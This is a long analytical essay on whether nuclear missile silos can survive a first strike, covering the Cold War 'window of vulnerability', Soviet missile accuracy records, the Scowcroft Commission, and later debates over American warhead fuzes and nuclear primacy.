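Shared errors can help the attacker as well as the defender. Suppose that the kill probability is 99 percent on nine days out of ten and, because of an unsuspected common fault, 69 percent on the tenth. The average is still 96 percent, and the attacker still expects 8 of the 200 silos to survive. But the chance that none survives is now 12 percent, compared with 0.03 percent if errors were independent, and there is a 10 percent chance that about 62 survive. A government willing to gamble might prefer these odds, but one that wanted to be confident of the result would not, because it could not know in advance whether the fault would affect its attack.

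The formula is even less accurate when both warheads aimed at a silo share the fault, because the second is then more likely to fail if the first does. If each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo, two independent warheads have a 96 percent chance. But the 80 percent could be an average over two possibilities. Four times out of five, the whole missile type performs well and each warhead has a 95 percent chance. One time out of five, it performs badly and each has a 20 percent chance. Two warheads then have only an 87 percent chance, and an average of 26 of the 200 silos survive instead of 8. Taking the warheads from two missiles of the same design does not solve this problem.

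### Fratricide and timing

Attacking warheads can also destroy one another, which analysts call fratricide. In its first thousandth of a second, a 550-kiloton explosion emits radiation that can disable another warhead up to 800 metres away. If two warheads reach a silo together, probably only one will explode. If the second arrives several seconds later, it meets the fireball and winds of several hundred kilometres per hour. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that the updraught could hold a two-ton boulder in the air. A warhead falls at about six kilometres per second, so hitting a pebble weighing a few grams would probably destroy it.

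Waiting for the debris to clear helps, but the larger pieces take up to 20 minutes to fall. Finer dust stays up longer and wears away the nose cone of an incoming warhead, making the warhead less accurate. American silos stood about eight kilometres apart, close enough for the clouds from separate explosions to merge within ten minutes into a single cloud over the whole missile field. A second warhead could therefore run into debris from an attack on a different silo.

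Nobody has tested any of this with real warheads, and Bunn and Tsipis thought only rough estimates were possible. They assumed that the second wave arrived ten minutes after the first, lost 5 percent of its warheads and had twice the usual error on re-entering the atmosphere. These assumptions, which they thought mild, lowered the share of silos destroyed from 72 to 65 percent.

The delay also gives the defender a chance to launch. A missile leaves its silo slowly enough to pass through the dust with little harm, and silos are undamaged wherever the first attacking missile failed. If the missiles in those silos, a quarter of the total, launched before the second wave arrived, the attacker would destroy only 56 percent of the force. The attacker might try to prevent this by exploding more warheads over the field at regular intervals to stop missiles as they climb. This tactic, known as pindown,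 uses warheads that the simple formula does not count.

A more pessimistic attacker might assume that only one warhead can ever explode at each silo. The second is then useful only if the first fails to arrive or explode. With 80 percent reliability, the chance that at least one of the two works is 96 percent, and multiplying this by the kill probability of a single working warhead gives the following results for the missiles in Press's example:

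| Number of the 200 silos expected to survive | CEP of 183 metres | CEP of 120 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Both warheads can explode | 42 | 13 |
| Only one warhead can explode | 70 | 22 |

Fratricide adds 28 surviving silos for the older missile and 9 for the newer one. An accurate warhead that explodes usually destroys the silo, so losing the next warhead matters little to the attacker. This gives some support to Press, who argues that better accuracy has greatly reduced the problem and allows an attacker to aim three or more warheads at one silo, where the limit used to be two. However, accuracy doesn't remove the hazard that an explosion leaves in the air. If the first warhead explodes but misses, the second still has to get through that hazard, and so do warheads on their way to neighbouring silos.

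### How wide the range becomes

Yield, reliability and hardness are uncertain too. No country has exploded a nuclear weapon next to a modern silo, so even the owner's figure for hardness is an estimate based on structural theory and on tests of scale models with chemical explosives. When the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, the hardest targets they were interested in were about a tenth as hard as the silos of 1983. Their atmospheric tests produced little data on blast pressures above 200 psi.

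Reliability is easier to test, but not under wartime conditions. Leitenberg recounts that in January 1967 some 40 percent of the newly deployed Minuteman II missiles were out of service for repairs, and that four successive attempts to launch a Minuteman from an operational silo failed in the late 1960s. Early problems like these may be a poor guide to how a mature missile performs, but they suggest how badly an untried system can fall short of its specifications.

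For their Soviet attack, Bunn and Tsipis varied each number separately. Starting from 72 percent of silos destroyed, a CEP 10 percent worse than expected lowered the result to 66 percent, and a reliability 10 percent worse lowered it to 67. A yield 25 percent lower gave 66, and silos 20 percent harder gave 68. None of these is dramatic. They then added the problems together:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Silos destroyed, no bias | Silos destroyed, bias of about 280 metres |
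|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| 75% reliability | 72% | 50% |
| Mild fratricide | 65% | 45% |
| All four numbers unfavourable | 45% | 31% |

(The caption to their table appears to swap two of the variations, giving 10 percent for yield and 25 percent for hardness. The formula reproduces their 45 percent with the figures in the main text, and gives about 48 percent with those in the caption.)

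The bottom row is close to a worst case for the attacker, since everything is unlikely to go wrong at once. Bunn and Tsipis conceded this and concluded overall that the attack would probably destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the silos. They objected to official estimates that gave a single figure based on an almost flawless attack. A defender has good reason to plan for such an attack, but the attacker has more to lose from optimism and has to consider how badly it could plausibly go. John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had already argued in the journal *International Security* in 1976 that operational uncertainties widened the range of possible outcomes. Bennett (1980), in *How to Assess the Survivability of U.S. ICBMs*, replaced the single figure with a probability distribution and found that the Soviet Union would face a very high risk in attacking American ICBMs, even with its more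 accurate missiles.

Firing more warheads was an inefficient remedy. In Bunn and Tsipis's unfavourable case, a third wave raised the share of silos destroyed from 45 to 57 percent, but the Soviet Union would have used another 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. Better accuracy was a much greater threat. With half the CEP, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80 percent of the force, even with some fratricide and unfavourable values for the other numbers, though that could still leave nearly 200 of the 1,000 silos in their example. Accuracy has this effect because a warhead twice as accurate as it needs to be can tolerate an error of 10 or 20 percent.

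## Could the Soviet Union have disarmed American silos around 1980?

In the late 1970s many American officials and analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs in their silos. They expected this "window of vulnerability" to last from the early 1980s until new American missiles were ready some years later. The episode is the best-documented test of a claimed first-strike capability, because historians can now compare the American estimates with Soviet test results. The newest Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American analysts thought, and could probably have destroyed between half and two-thirds of the silos. Even if an attack had destroyed every silo, the American submarines at sea would have survived.

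### How MIRVs changed the exchange

When each missile carried one warhead, an attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo had to use two missiles to destroy at most one. A country with 1,000 missiles could therefore attack only 500 of an equal rival's silos, and would have no missiles left afterwards. MIRVs reversed the ratio by putting several independently targeted warheads on one missile. With a ten-warhead missile, an attacker can aim two warheads at each of five silos, and if each pair has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, that one missile will destroy four on average.

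The gain in warheads depends on what the destroyed missiles were carrying:

| Warheads on each missile under attack | Attacking warheads used | Missiles destroyed, on average | Warheads destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 40 |

Loading many warheads onto one missile therefore makes it more useful in a first strike and also a more attractive target. If two countries keep such missiles in silos, each stands to gain by firing first.

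The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974, when the United States had nearly finished deploying the three-warhead Minuteman III. The Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year. Its three new missiles, which Western governments called the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18, carried four, six and eight warheads respectively, and an improved SS-18 carried ten.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a claim common in the late 1970s, that the Soviet Union would shortly be able to destroy about 90 percent of the American ICBM force with as few as 210 of its own 1,400 missiles. The figure of 210 matches simple arithmetic. The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, so two warheads for each came to 2,108, and 210 missiles with ten warheads carry 2,100. The Soviet Union would have kept nearly 1,200 ICBMs and the United States about 105. Counted in warheads the trade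 looks much less impressive, since the American ICBMs carried only about 2,150 warheads and the attack would have used up almost as many. (An attack in 1980 would also have taken more than 210 missiles. According to the deployment figures that Podvig reproduces, the Soviet Union had 120 of the improved ten-warhead SS-18s that year, and passed 210 only in 1982.)

### Team B and the intelligence estimates

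Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, already thought the Soviet Union was close to being able to disarm the Minuteman force while holding back a large reserve to coerce the United States during the war. American intelligence agencies were less alarmed. They estimated that the first MIRVed Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres, and expected the next generation to achieve 280 metres in the early 1980s.

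In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let three groups of outside experts examine the same intelligence as the government's analysts. Two groups worked on technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and became famous as Team B. In its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B accused the government's analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It argued that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war, that official estimates had understated the accuracy of Soviet ICBMs, and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

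Team B had a fair point about the official record, since intelligence analysts saw no reason in 1964 to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in ICBMs, and by 1970 it had more. But Bush's office had deliberately chosen members with a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. The members had at most twelve weeks and admitted that their haste had left flaws. They also did not try to judge whether Soviet ambitions could succeed against American forces, so their report shows what they thought Soviet leaders wanted rather than what a first strike could do. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) praised the two technical groups but concluded that the choice of members for the group on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" its findings.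 The committee did not rule on who was right about the Soviet Union.

Two changes then made the official estimates much more pessimistic. After 1976 the agencies generally assumed a CEP of about 400 metres for the first MIRVed missiles, instead of 470. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of all three. American analysts apparently took these for the new generation they had expected in the 1980s, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. By 1981 they estimated that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo would destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman force, and about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. A 1978 projection had been even more pessimistic, with no more than about 17 of 1,000 missiles surviving in 1988.

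### Nitze's argument

An attack that destroyed every silo would still have left the United States with most of its nuclear weapons. In 1983 its submarines carried about 5,000 warheads, more than twice as many as its ICBMs did, and it had some 330 bombers. Paul Nitze made the best-known attempt to explain why the silos mattered anyway. He was a former deputy secretary of defense who had helped negotiate the first US-Soviet strategic arms agreements and had advised Team B.

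*The Nitze Scenario* describes a Soviet attack that destroys the American silos while limiting civilian deaths, leaving the president with submarines and bombers. Submarine missiles of the time were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, and bombers would take hours to arrive, so the obvious remaining targets were cities, whose residents the Soviets would already have evacuated or sheltered. If the United States attacked those cities, the Soviets would use their reserve forces against American ones. The president could retaliate and lose perhaps 100 million Americans, or give in. Nitze worried less that a president would actually surrender than that Soviet leaders would take bigger risks because they thought it possible. In another crisis like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States might be the country that backed down.

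Nitze put this case to Jimmy Carter, then the Democratic candidate for president, at a meeting in Plains, Georgia, in July 1976. He cited a study in which American retaliation in the mid-1980s killed only 4.5 percent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defense, objected that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defense and American targeting. Evacuation would also leave factories exposed. American intelligence agencies estimated in December 1980 that the submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy by value, above the half of Soviet industry that McNamara had demanded.

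Nitze was right that assured destruction has a gap, because having the means to retaliate does not guarantee the will. But that gives an attacker very little to rely on. A Soviet leader would have had to set off about 2,000 nuclear weapons on American territory and then trust the president to reason calmly about the next exchange. If fear of losing cities could keep the president from retaliating after such an attack, it could surely also keep a Soviet leader from launching one.

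### What the Soviet records show

Podvig's evidence comes mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. Flight tests of the improved SS-17 produced a CEP of about 400 metres, and the improved SS-18 and SS-19 performed similarly. Soviet planners worked with figures of 350 to 400 metres. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them from 1988. American analysts corrected part of the error in 1985, when they revised their estimate of the SS-19's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

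The table uses the kill-probability formula to estimate how much this matters in an attack that aims two 500-kiloton warheads at each of 1,000 Minuteman silos. The calculation uses Podvig's assumptions that the silos could withstand 1,500 psi and that 85 percent of the attacking missiles worked.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Silos destroyed | Silos left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 metres | American estimate, optimistic for the attacker | 90% | 100 |
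| 280 metres | American estimate, pessimistic for the attacker | 79% | 210 |
| 350 metres | Soviet planners, optimistic | 64% | 360 |
| 400 metres | Soviet planners, pessimistic | 55% | 450 |

The two American figures are close to the official estimates of 75 to 80 percent for 1981 and 90 percent for the mid-1980s. An error of about 130 metres in the CEP was therefore enough to make a serious but incomplete attack look nearly disarming.

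The mistake about the first MIRVed missiles was larger. Their CEP was 650 to 700 metres, so two of their 400-kiloton warheads aimed at each silo would have destroyed only about a fifth to a quarter of the silos. The estimate of 470 metres already overstated the missiles' accuracy, although Team B thought it understated it, and the later change to 400 metres increased the error.

Podvig also calculated how many Minuteman silos would have survived in each year, using the missiles the Soviet Union actually had, and compared the results with the American projections. In 1991 the Soviet force barely reached the capability that American analysts had reported a decade earlier. When he put the American figures for accuracy and yield into his model, it reproduced the American projections, so the gap comes from the figures, not the method. His model also leaves out fratricide and takes its accuracy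 figures from test flights shorter than wartime ones, and both simplifications probably favour the attacker. Bunn and Tsipis had assumed a CEP in line with the American estimates, so even their doubts about a Soviet attack were probably too mild.

Podvig's evidence rules out the near-total destruction of Minuteman missiles that Americans feared in the early 1980s. But his conclusion that the Soviet force could never have destroyed most of them goes a little further than his data. By his own accuracy figures, the improved Soviet missiles could have destroyed more than half, and by 1991 the force could apparently have destroyed about three-quarters.

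American analysts also thought Soviet silos were far harder than they were. Estimates ran to 5,000 psi and sometimes to between 15,000 and 25,000. The Soviet figures for 1979 are much lower:

| Blast pressure the silo could withstand | Number of Soviet silos |
|---|---|
| 1,500 psi | 334 |
| 900 psi | 284 |
| 450 psi | 200 |
| 150 psi | 60 |
| 30 psi | 520 |

More than a third of the Soviet silos could withstand no more than 30 psi, less than the 100 psi that Wohlstetter had once imagined for civilian shelters. In 1978 American analysts expected about 650 Soviet ICBMs to survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 of roughly 1,400 would have survived in 1979, and thinks the number fell steadily afterwards as American missiles improved. Proportionally, then, Soviet silos were probably in more danger than American ones. The Soviet Union also depended more on its silos,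 because it kept most of its long-range nuclear force in them.

The records also weaken Nitze's political argument. A first-strike capability could have made Soviet leaders more confident only if they believed they had one, and their own planners had the test results. Colin Gray, an American strategist who had written a book on the next American ICBM, observed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981) that nobody could cite a Soviet authority in support of the "window" thesis. He thought Soviet planners would worry that the United States might launch its missiles while under attack. American leaders could still have become more timid because they believed their own estimates, regardless of what Soviet missiles could do.

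### Evidence of intent

The Soviet Union may still have wanted to disarm the United States even though it couldn't, so Podvig looks at where it put its effort. After a long internal dispute around 1970, Soviet leaders chose to put MIRVed missiles in hardened silos so that the country could retaliate, instead of keeping vulnerable missiles that were useful only for striking first. Engineers designed the new missiles to launch within about three minutes of a nuclear attack on their silo. From 1976 the government ran a programme to protect missiles and electronics against radiation, and it kept developing mobile ICBMs despite repeated failures. It also tested a warhead that could steer itself to the target, which would have greatly improved accuracy, but shelved the project in 1980.

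The shelved warhead is Podvig's best evidence, since a country intent on destroying silos would have had good reason to continue the project. The Soviet Union did revive it in 1984, but never deployed the warhead. The programmes to protect missiles are more ambiguous evidence, because a government that planned to strike first and then threaten the enemy with the missiles it had kept in reserve, as Lambeth and Nitze feared, would also want missiles that could survive. Podvig writes that accuracy was not a high priority, but he acknowledges that it was a main goal of the improved missiles that began testing in 1977. He attributes the size of the build-up largely to inertia and the influence of the missile design bureaus. Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War also denied seeking a first-strike capability. Together, this evidence makes a retaliatory purpose more likely, but the evidence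 on motives is considerably weaker than the evidence on accuracy.

### Where to put the MX

The United States responded to the window of vulnerability by developing a new ICBM, the MX, which carried ten accurate warheads and was meant to be able to destroy Soviet silos. But in an ordinary silo, the MX would itself be an especially valuable target, because the Soviets could destroy ten warheads by hitting a single aim point. The debate for years was therefore about where to put it.

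In 1976 Nitze had proposed building a large number of cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random, so that an attacker would have to hit all the shelters. The government developed a version of this for the MX. If two warheads aimed at a shelter have an 80 percent chance of destroying it, the attacker uses more warheads than it destroys once there are more than four shelters for each ten-warhead missile, because it then takes over eight warheads to destroy an average of eight. But the shelters needed so much land that they provoked strong local opposition. The Soviet Union could also respond by adding warheads, perhaps for less than the United States paid to add shelters. Podvig found that Soviet designers had considered an SS-18 with as many as 38 warheads before the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 froze the number on existing missiles.

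In November 1982 President Reagan proposed packing 100 missiles into 100 very hard silos, so close together that the first attacking warheads to explode would destroy or deflect the ones behind them, an effect called fratricide. The silos had to be hard enough that one explosion could not destroy two of them, and engineers had not yet demonstrated such hardness. Planners also considered putting the missiles in aircraft on continuous patrol or deep underground, but neither option could be ready in the 1980s.

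### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan asked a bipartisan panel under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, to settle the matter. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) agreed that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos with only part of its own ICBM force. But it argued that it was a mistake to assess the silos in isolation, because an attacker could not surprise silos, bombers and submarines all at once.

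A Soviet first strike would have been difficult to time. Soviet submarines near the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, but their missiles were not accurate enough to destroy silos. Soviet ICBMs were accurate enough, but they took longer to arrive.

- If the Soviet Union launched both at the same moment, nuclear weapons would explode on the bomber bases more than a quarter of an hour before any reached the silos. The president could use that time to launch the ICBMs, knowing beyond doubt that the attack was real.
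- If the submarines waited so that all the warheads landed together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches and most of the alert bombers would take off before their bases were hit.

Either way, the American submarines already at sea would survive.

This reasoning applies better to the force as a whole than to the silos. A Soviet planner who accepted that the bombers would escape could still time the attack so that there was no early proof of it before the silos were hit. The Commission conceded this and relied on the other forces, and on the attacker's own doubts, to deter such an attack. The quarter of an hour also helps only if a president is able and willing to give the order while bombs are exploding on American soil. Air & Space Forces Magazine pointed out in July 1983 that the argument would hold only while Soviet submarine missiles remained too inaccurate to threaten silos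 and American submarines remained safe. The Commission overestimated the danger to the silos, but its case for the whole force did not depend on their survival.

Its recommendations were less consistent with each other. It proposed a small ICBM with a single warhead, because an attacker who has to use one or two warheads to destroy one gains nothing. It also proposed putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, where 20 ten-warhead SS-18s could aim two warheads at each missile and put 1,000 American warheads at risk. The Commission defended this mainly on other grounds, arguing that the United States needed to be able to threaten hard Soviet targets, wanted something to bargain with in arms control, and would look weak if it cancelled the missile after spending $5 billion. It considered 100 missiles too few to threaten the whole Soviet silo force. The plan was also cheaper, at $14.6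 billion over five years against $22.9 billion for the closely spaced silos, although the small missile would add $5.3 billion. Reagan endorsed the report on 19 April 1983, according to the State Department, and chose silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming for the MX.

The Commission expected missile guidance to keep improving and submarine missiles to be accurate enough to threaten hardened targets in the 1990s. It thought that a reasonable chance of survival for fixed silos "may not outlast this century".

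## Have modern accuracy and fuzes ended the protection of silos?

Concrete no longer gives a silo much protection against an American warhead that works. This change came roughly when the Scowcroft Commission expected it. In the 1990s, American submarine missiles became accurate enough to threaten silos, and since 2009 a new fuze has extended that ability to the rest of the submarine force. These improvements still don't make a disarming strike possible, because missile failures would spare some silos and Russia keeps many of its weapons elsewhere.

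### From 9 percent to 90 percent

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued since 2006 that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a May 2017 policy brief from the Belfer Center, they estimate that the chance of a warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent by 2017. They credit better missile guidance and more precise navigation by the submarines, since an error in the launch position tends to make the missile miss its target. At these odds, they argue, a plausible attack could eliminate a force of 200 silos. The 90 percent estimate can account for only a low rate of missile failure.

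If the 1985 warhead had a yield of 100 kilotons and the silo could withstand 3,000 psi, a 9 percent chance of destroying it implies a CEP of a little over 400 metres, about four times the figure for American missiles by 2010. Modern missiles do not rely on GPS for their accuracy. According to Press, they correct their course by the stars, and the United States generally keeps its nuclear weapons independent of outside signals because an enemy could jam or fake the signals, or destroy the satellites. The gain in accuracy should therefore not disappear in the first hours of a war.

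The improvement in submarine missiles matters more than a similar improvement in ICBMs would, because American submarines can now attack bomber bases and silos at the same time. The Scowcroft Commission based its argument about timing on an attacker being unable to do this.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, summarises why Lieber and Press think fratricide no longer limits an attacker to two warheads per silo. In 1985 about a quarter of American ICBM warheads and nearly all submarine warheads would have missed a silo. Today some would fail to arrive, but none would miss. Unlike a warhead that explodes off target, one that never arrives does not interfere with the next. But "none would miss" is too strong for the most numerous American warhead, even with its new fuze.

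### The height-adjusting fuze

That warhead is the W76-1, which has a yield of 100 kilotons. The US Navy began receiving it in 2009, and by early 2017 its submarines carried roughly 890 warheads, about 506 of which were W76-1s. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) explains how the W76-1's fuze makes the warhead more effective without making the missile more accurate.

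An explosion in the air close above a silo can destroy it, as can one on the ground. The points at which a given warhead could explode and destroy the silo form a dome over it. For a 100-kiloton warhead and a silo that can withstand 10,000 psi, the dome extends about 100 metres from the silo along the ground. That is also roughly the circular error probable (CEP) of the Trident II missile, the radius within which half its warheads are expected to land. Warheads come down at a slant, so one that would land beyond the silo and outside the dome may pass through the dome first. If its fuze is set for a single height, it can leave the dome before it explodes.

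The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much. If the warhead is higher than expected, it will overshoot, so the fuze sets it to explode earlier, inside the dome. A warhead that falls short may never reach the dome, so planners aim slightly beyond the silo to make such misses rarer. The fuze cannot correct for a miss to one side, a map error, or winds the warhead meets after the measurement.

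The first two columns of percentages below come from Kristensen and colleagues and apply to one working warhead. The last two columns show how many of 136 silos would survive an attack with two warheads per silo, calculated from their figures for the new fuze.

| Silo hardness | Older fuze | New fuze | Silos left if every missile works | Silos left at 80% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 psi | about 50% | 86% | 3 | 13 |
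| 2,000 psi | 83% | 99% | practically none | 6 |

To reach 86 percent without the new fuze, the missile's CEP would have to fall from 100 metres to about 62. Press describes the fuze as equivalent to a 40 percent improvement in accuracy, which is almost the same thing. (He cites Kristensen and colleagues, so this confirms the arithmetic and not the underlying estimate.)

Russia had 136 silo-based ICBMs when Kristensen and colleagues wrote. They thought the United States could destroy essentially all of the silos by aiming two warheads at each. That attack would have used 272 warheads, or 54 percent of the W76-1s then deployed, and left the United States with 79 percent of its ballistic missile warheads. But if one missile in five failed, about five silos would survive even with a perfect fuze. Aiming a third warhead at each silo would reduce the 13 survivors in the table to about 4, but would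 use 408 warheads.

Hardening used to protect silos much better than it does now. Leitenberg wrote in 1985 that rebuilding a 300 psi silo to withstand 2,000 psi would probably remove the threat from a moderately accurate missile. Now, increasing a silo's hardness from 2,000 to 10,000 psi lowers the W76-1 warhead's chance of destroying it only from 99 to 86 percent.

The hardness of Russian silos is also uncertain. According to Kristensen and colleagues, American planners assume that some can withstand 10,000 psi or more, but Soviet records for 1979 list none above 1,500. At 1,500 psi, the standard formula gives a 100-kiloton ground burst a 93 percent chance of destroying a silo even without the new fuze. If Russia has not made its silos much harder since then, the fuze added less than the claimed tripling of the force's killing power, but the silos are even more vulnerable than American planners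 assume.

The navy wanted the fuze for attacks on hard targets. The W88, a larger submarine warhead, already had a similar fuze, but the navy had only 400 W88s, and the START II arms treaty was expected to retire the MX missile. A 1994 government study found that an adjustable fuze would allow fewer W76 warheads to cover the targets in Russia.

### Lower yields and conventional weapons

Better accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller explosions. Press estimates that the newest American nuclear bomb, the B61-12, lands within perhaps 30 metres of its target. He argues that accurate low-yield weapons can destroy hard targets by exploding in the air, whereas Cold War planners needed large explosions on the ground. Ground bursts suck up soil and spread it as radioactive fallout, while a high enough airburst creates little or no fallout. If a disarming strike no longer had to kill millions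 of civilians, a strong reason not to attempt one would weaken.

The W76-1 attack on very hard silos would not have this advantage. The fireball of a 100-kiloton explosion has a radius of more than 200 metres, so it would touch the ground wherever the warhead exploded inside a dome about 100 metres high. A low-fallout attack needs much smaller warheads or softer targets. The B61-12 can produce small explosions, but an aircraft has to carry it to the silo, which gives the defender far more time to react than a submarine missile would.

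Conventional weapons would avoid fallout completely, but in their 2016 reply to critics, Lieber and Press reject the idea that such weapons already make nuclear ones unnecessary. The largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, while the weakest American nuclear weapon has a force of about 300 tons. Because destructive radius grows with the cube root of explosive force, the nuclear weapon's radius is four to five times as large. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, so jamming, air defences or bad weather could easily make it fail.

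By 2023, Press was more optimistic about conventional attacks and expected that attackers would "in the near future" be able to use mostly conventional weapons. Ludvik thinks conventional weapons can already destroy silos and may eventually threaten nuclear forces more than better nuclear weapons do. He notes that governments considering attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons have usually preferred conventional means. That preference makes an attack on a few sites easier to imagine. The 2016 argument is more convincing for an attack on a hundred or more silos, because nearly every bomb would have to hit and many aircraft would have to fly deep into defended territory.

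### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Lieber and Press first attracted wide attention with a computer model of a surprise American attack on Russia's whole long-range nuclear force. They presented the result in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006) in *Foreign Affairs*, then in a longer article, *The End of MAD?* (2006), in *International Security*. They chose Russia as the hardest case, reasoning that if the United States could disarm Russia, it could disarm any other country.

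The model assigned 2,890 American weapons to 799 targets, with the most accurate weapons going to the hardest targets and the fastest to the forces that could react most quickly. It assigned at least one submarine warhead or stealthy cruise missile to every Russian weapon system, so that Russian leaders would have almost no warning. The attack came on an ordinary peacetime day, with Russia's submarines in port, bombers at their bases and mobile missiles in garrison. Lieber and Press argued that this was realistic. Russian missile submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, compared with 60 in 1990.

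They found that the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and ICBM. This remained true if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than assumed, if only 70 percent of the weapons worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder. They acknowledged that a real attack was unlikely and would involve many uncertainties.

These tests are less severe than they sound. Making a silo 50 percent harder shortens the lethal radius by only 13 percent, which has about the same effect as making the missile's CEP 14 percent larger. The tests also change only one number at a time, whereas Bunn and Tsipis had found that moderate problems weakened an attack most when several occurred together.

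The reliability test is the hardest to pass. If 2,890 weapons were spread as evenly as possible, 493 targets would get four each and the other 306 would get three. If each weapon had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, about 12 targets would receive no working weapon. Planners could get around this by replacing missiles that visibly failed, or by sending more weapons to the targets that mattered most. The result would then depend on how well they did this, as well as on accuracy.

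The model came before the new W76 fuze entered service. Lieber and Press wrote that the warhead could then explode only well above the ground, which made it a poor weapon against silos. If so, its chance of destroying a very hard silo with the old fuze was lower than the 50 percent that Kristensen and colleagues use for comparison, and the new fuze made a bigger difference than they calculated.

### Objections to the silo arithmetic

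Few critics have disputed that accurate warheads can destroy silos. James Wirtz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, came closest in the letters published as Lantis, Sauer and colleagues' *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007). He objected to relying on American weapons working perfectly, and Lieber and Press replied that their model had not assumed this. After their 2017 article, the same journal published *New Era or New Error?* (2018), in which Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas responded to the article and Lieber and Press answered them. Ludvik accepted almost all of Lieber and Press's argument about silos.

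Errors shared by many warheads are still a concern, and may matter more for small warheads, which have a shorter lethal radius than those in Bunn and Tsipis's example. For W76-1 warheads aimed at a 10,000 psi silo, a shared sideways error of 100 metres would put the average warhead at the edge of the dome, where the fuze could not help. American missiles may well have smaller shared errors than missiles of the 1970s did, but peacetime tests cannot prove it.

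### From silos to a whole arsenal

Most objections concern Russia's weapons outside silos. In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006) and *Open to question* (2006), his reply in *Foreign Affairs*, Podvig disputed the view that Russia's force was decaying. The new Topol-M missile had failed only one of its 15 flight tests, and old missiles still performed well after 25 years in their silos. The United States had also halved its ICBM force since the Cold War, so Podvig thought the Russian cuts were a poor measure of decline.

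That last point does not help Russia much. As Lieber and Press replied, equal cuts on both sides still leave the attacker with fewer targets, and American weapons had meanwhile become deadlier. Podvig's point about mobile missiles is stronger. He expected them to make up about half of Russia's land-based force by the end of the decade and thought those outside their garrisons would have a good chance of surviving. There was some evidence that up to a quarter were in the field in normal times. Lieber and Press admitted that solid evidence was scarce and relied on interviews with a few experts, who believed that at times none were in the field.

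Podvig also argued that nobody in Moscow expected an attack without warning. A crisis would give Russia time to send submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles. In their reply on his website, Lieber and Press agreed that a surprise attack was very unlikely and that an alert would make Russia's forces less vulnerable. They had already written in *The End of MAD?* that a strike on an alerted Russian force "would still likely fail". They still worried that dispersing missiles in a crisis could look like preparation for an attack and tempt the United States to strike first. They thought this was more likely with China than with Russia.

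Wirtz argued that leaders have no reason to launch a surprise attack when one is possible, and that the enemy will probably be on alert by the time they have a reason. He also noted that the modelled attack might last several days, with bombers flying more than one mission, and did not target Russia's command posts. Surviving commanders might therefore have time to organise some retaliation. By comparing the attack with an earlier study, he estimated that it would kill or injure about 25 million Russians, so it was not the low-fallout strike that Lieber and Press later described.

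Yegor Gaidar, a former Russian prime minister, complained in the *Financial Times* that articles like Lieber and Press's were dangerous. They replied that he had not rebutted any of their main claims. Podvig, however, had rebutted at least one by showing how much their result depended on catching Russia unprepared. Their model is good evidence that an unalerted Russian force was vulnerable in 2006, but weak evidence that the United States could have disarmed Russia in a crisis.

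The 2017 version of the argument extends it from silos to hidden weapons on the grounds that sensors have improved, but it has a similar gap. Ludvik points out that its evidence on submarines comes from the Cold War and that its detailed study of mobile missiles covers North Korea, which is much smaller than Russia or China. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* concludes that technology does not yet threaten the hidden part of either the American or Russian force.

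### The three forces in 2025 and 2026

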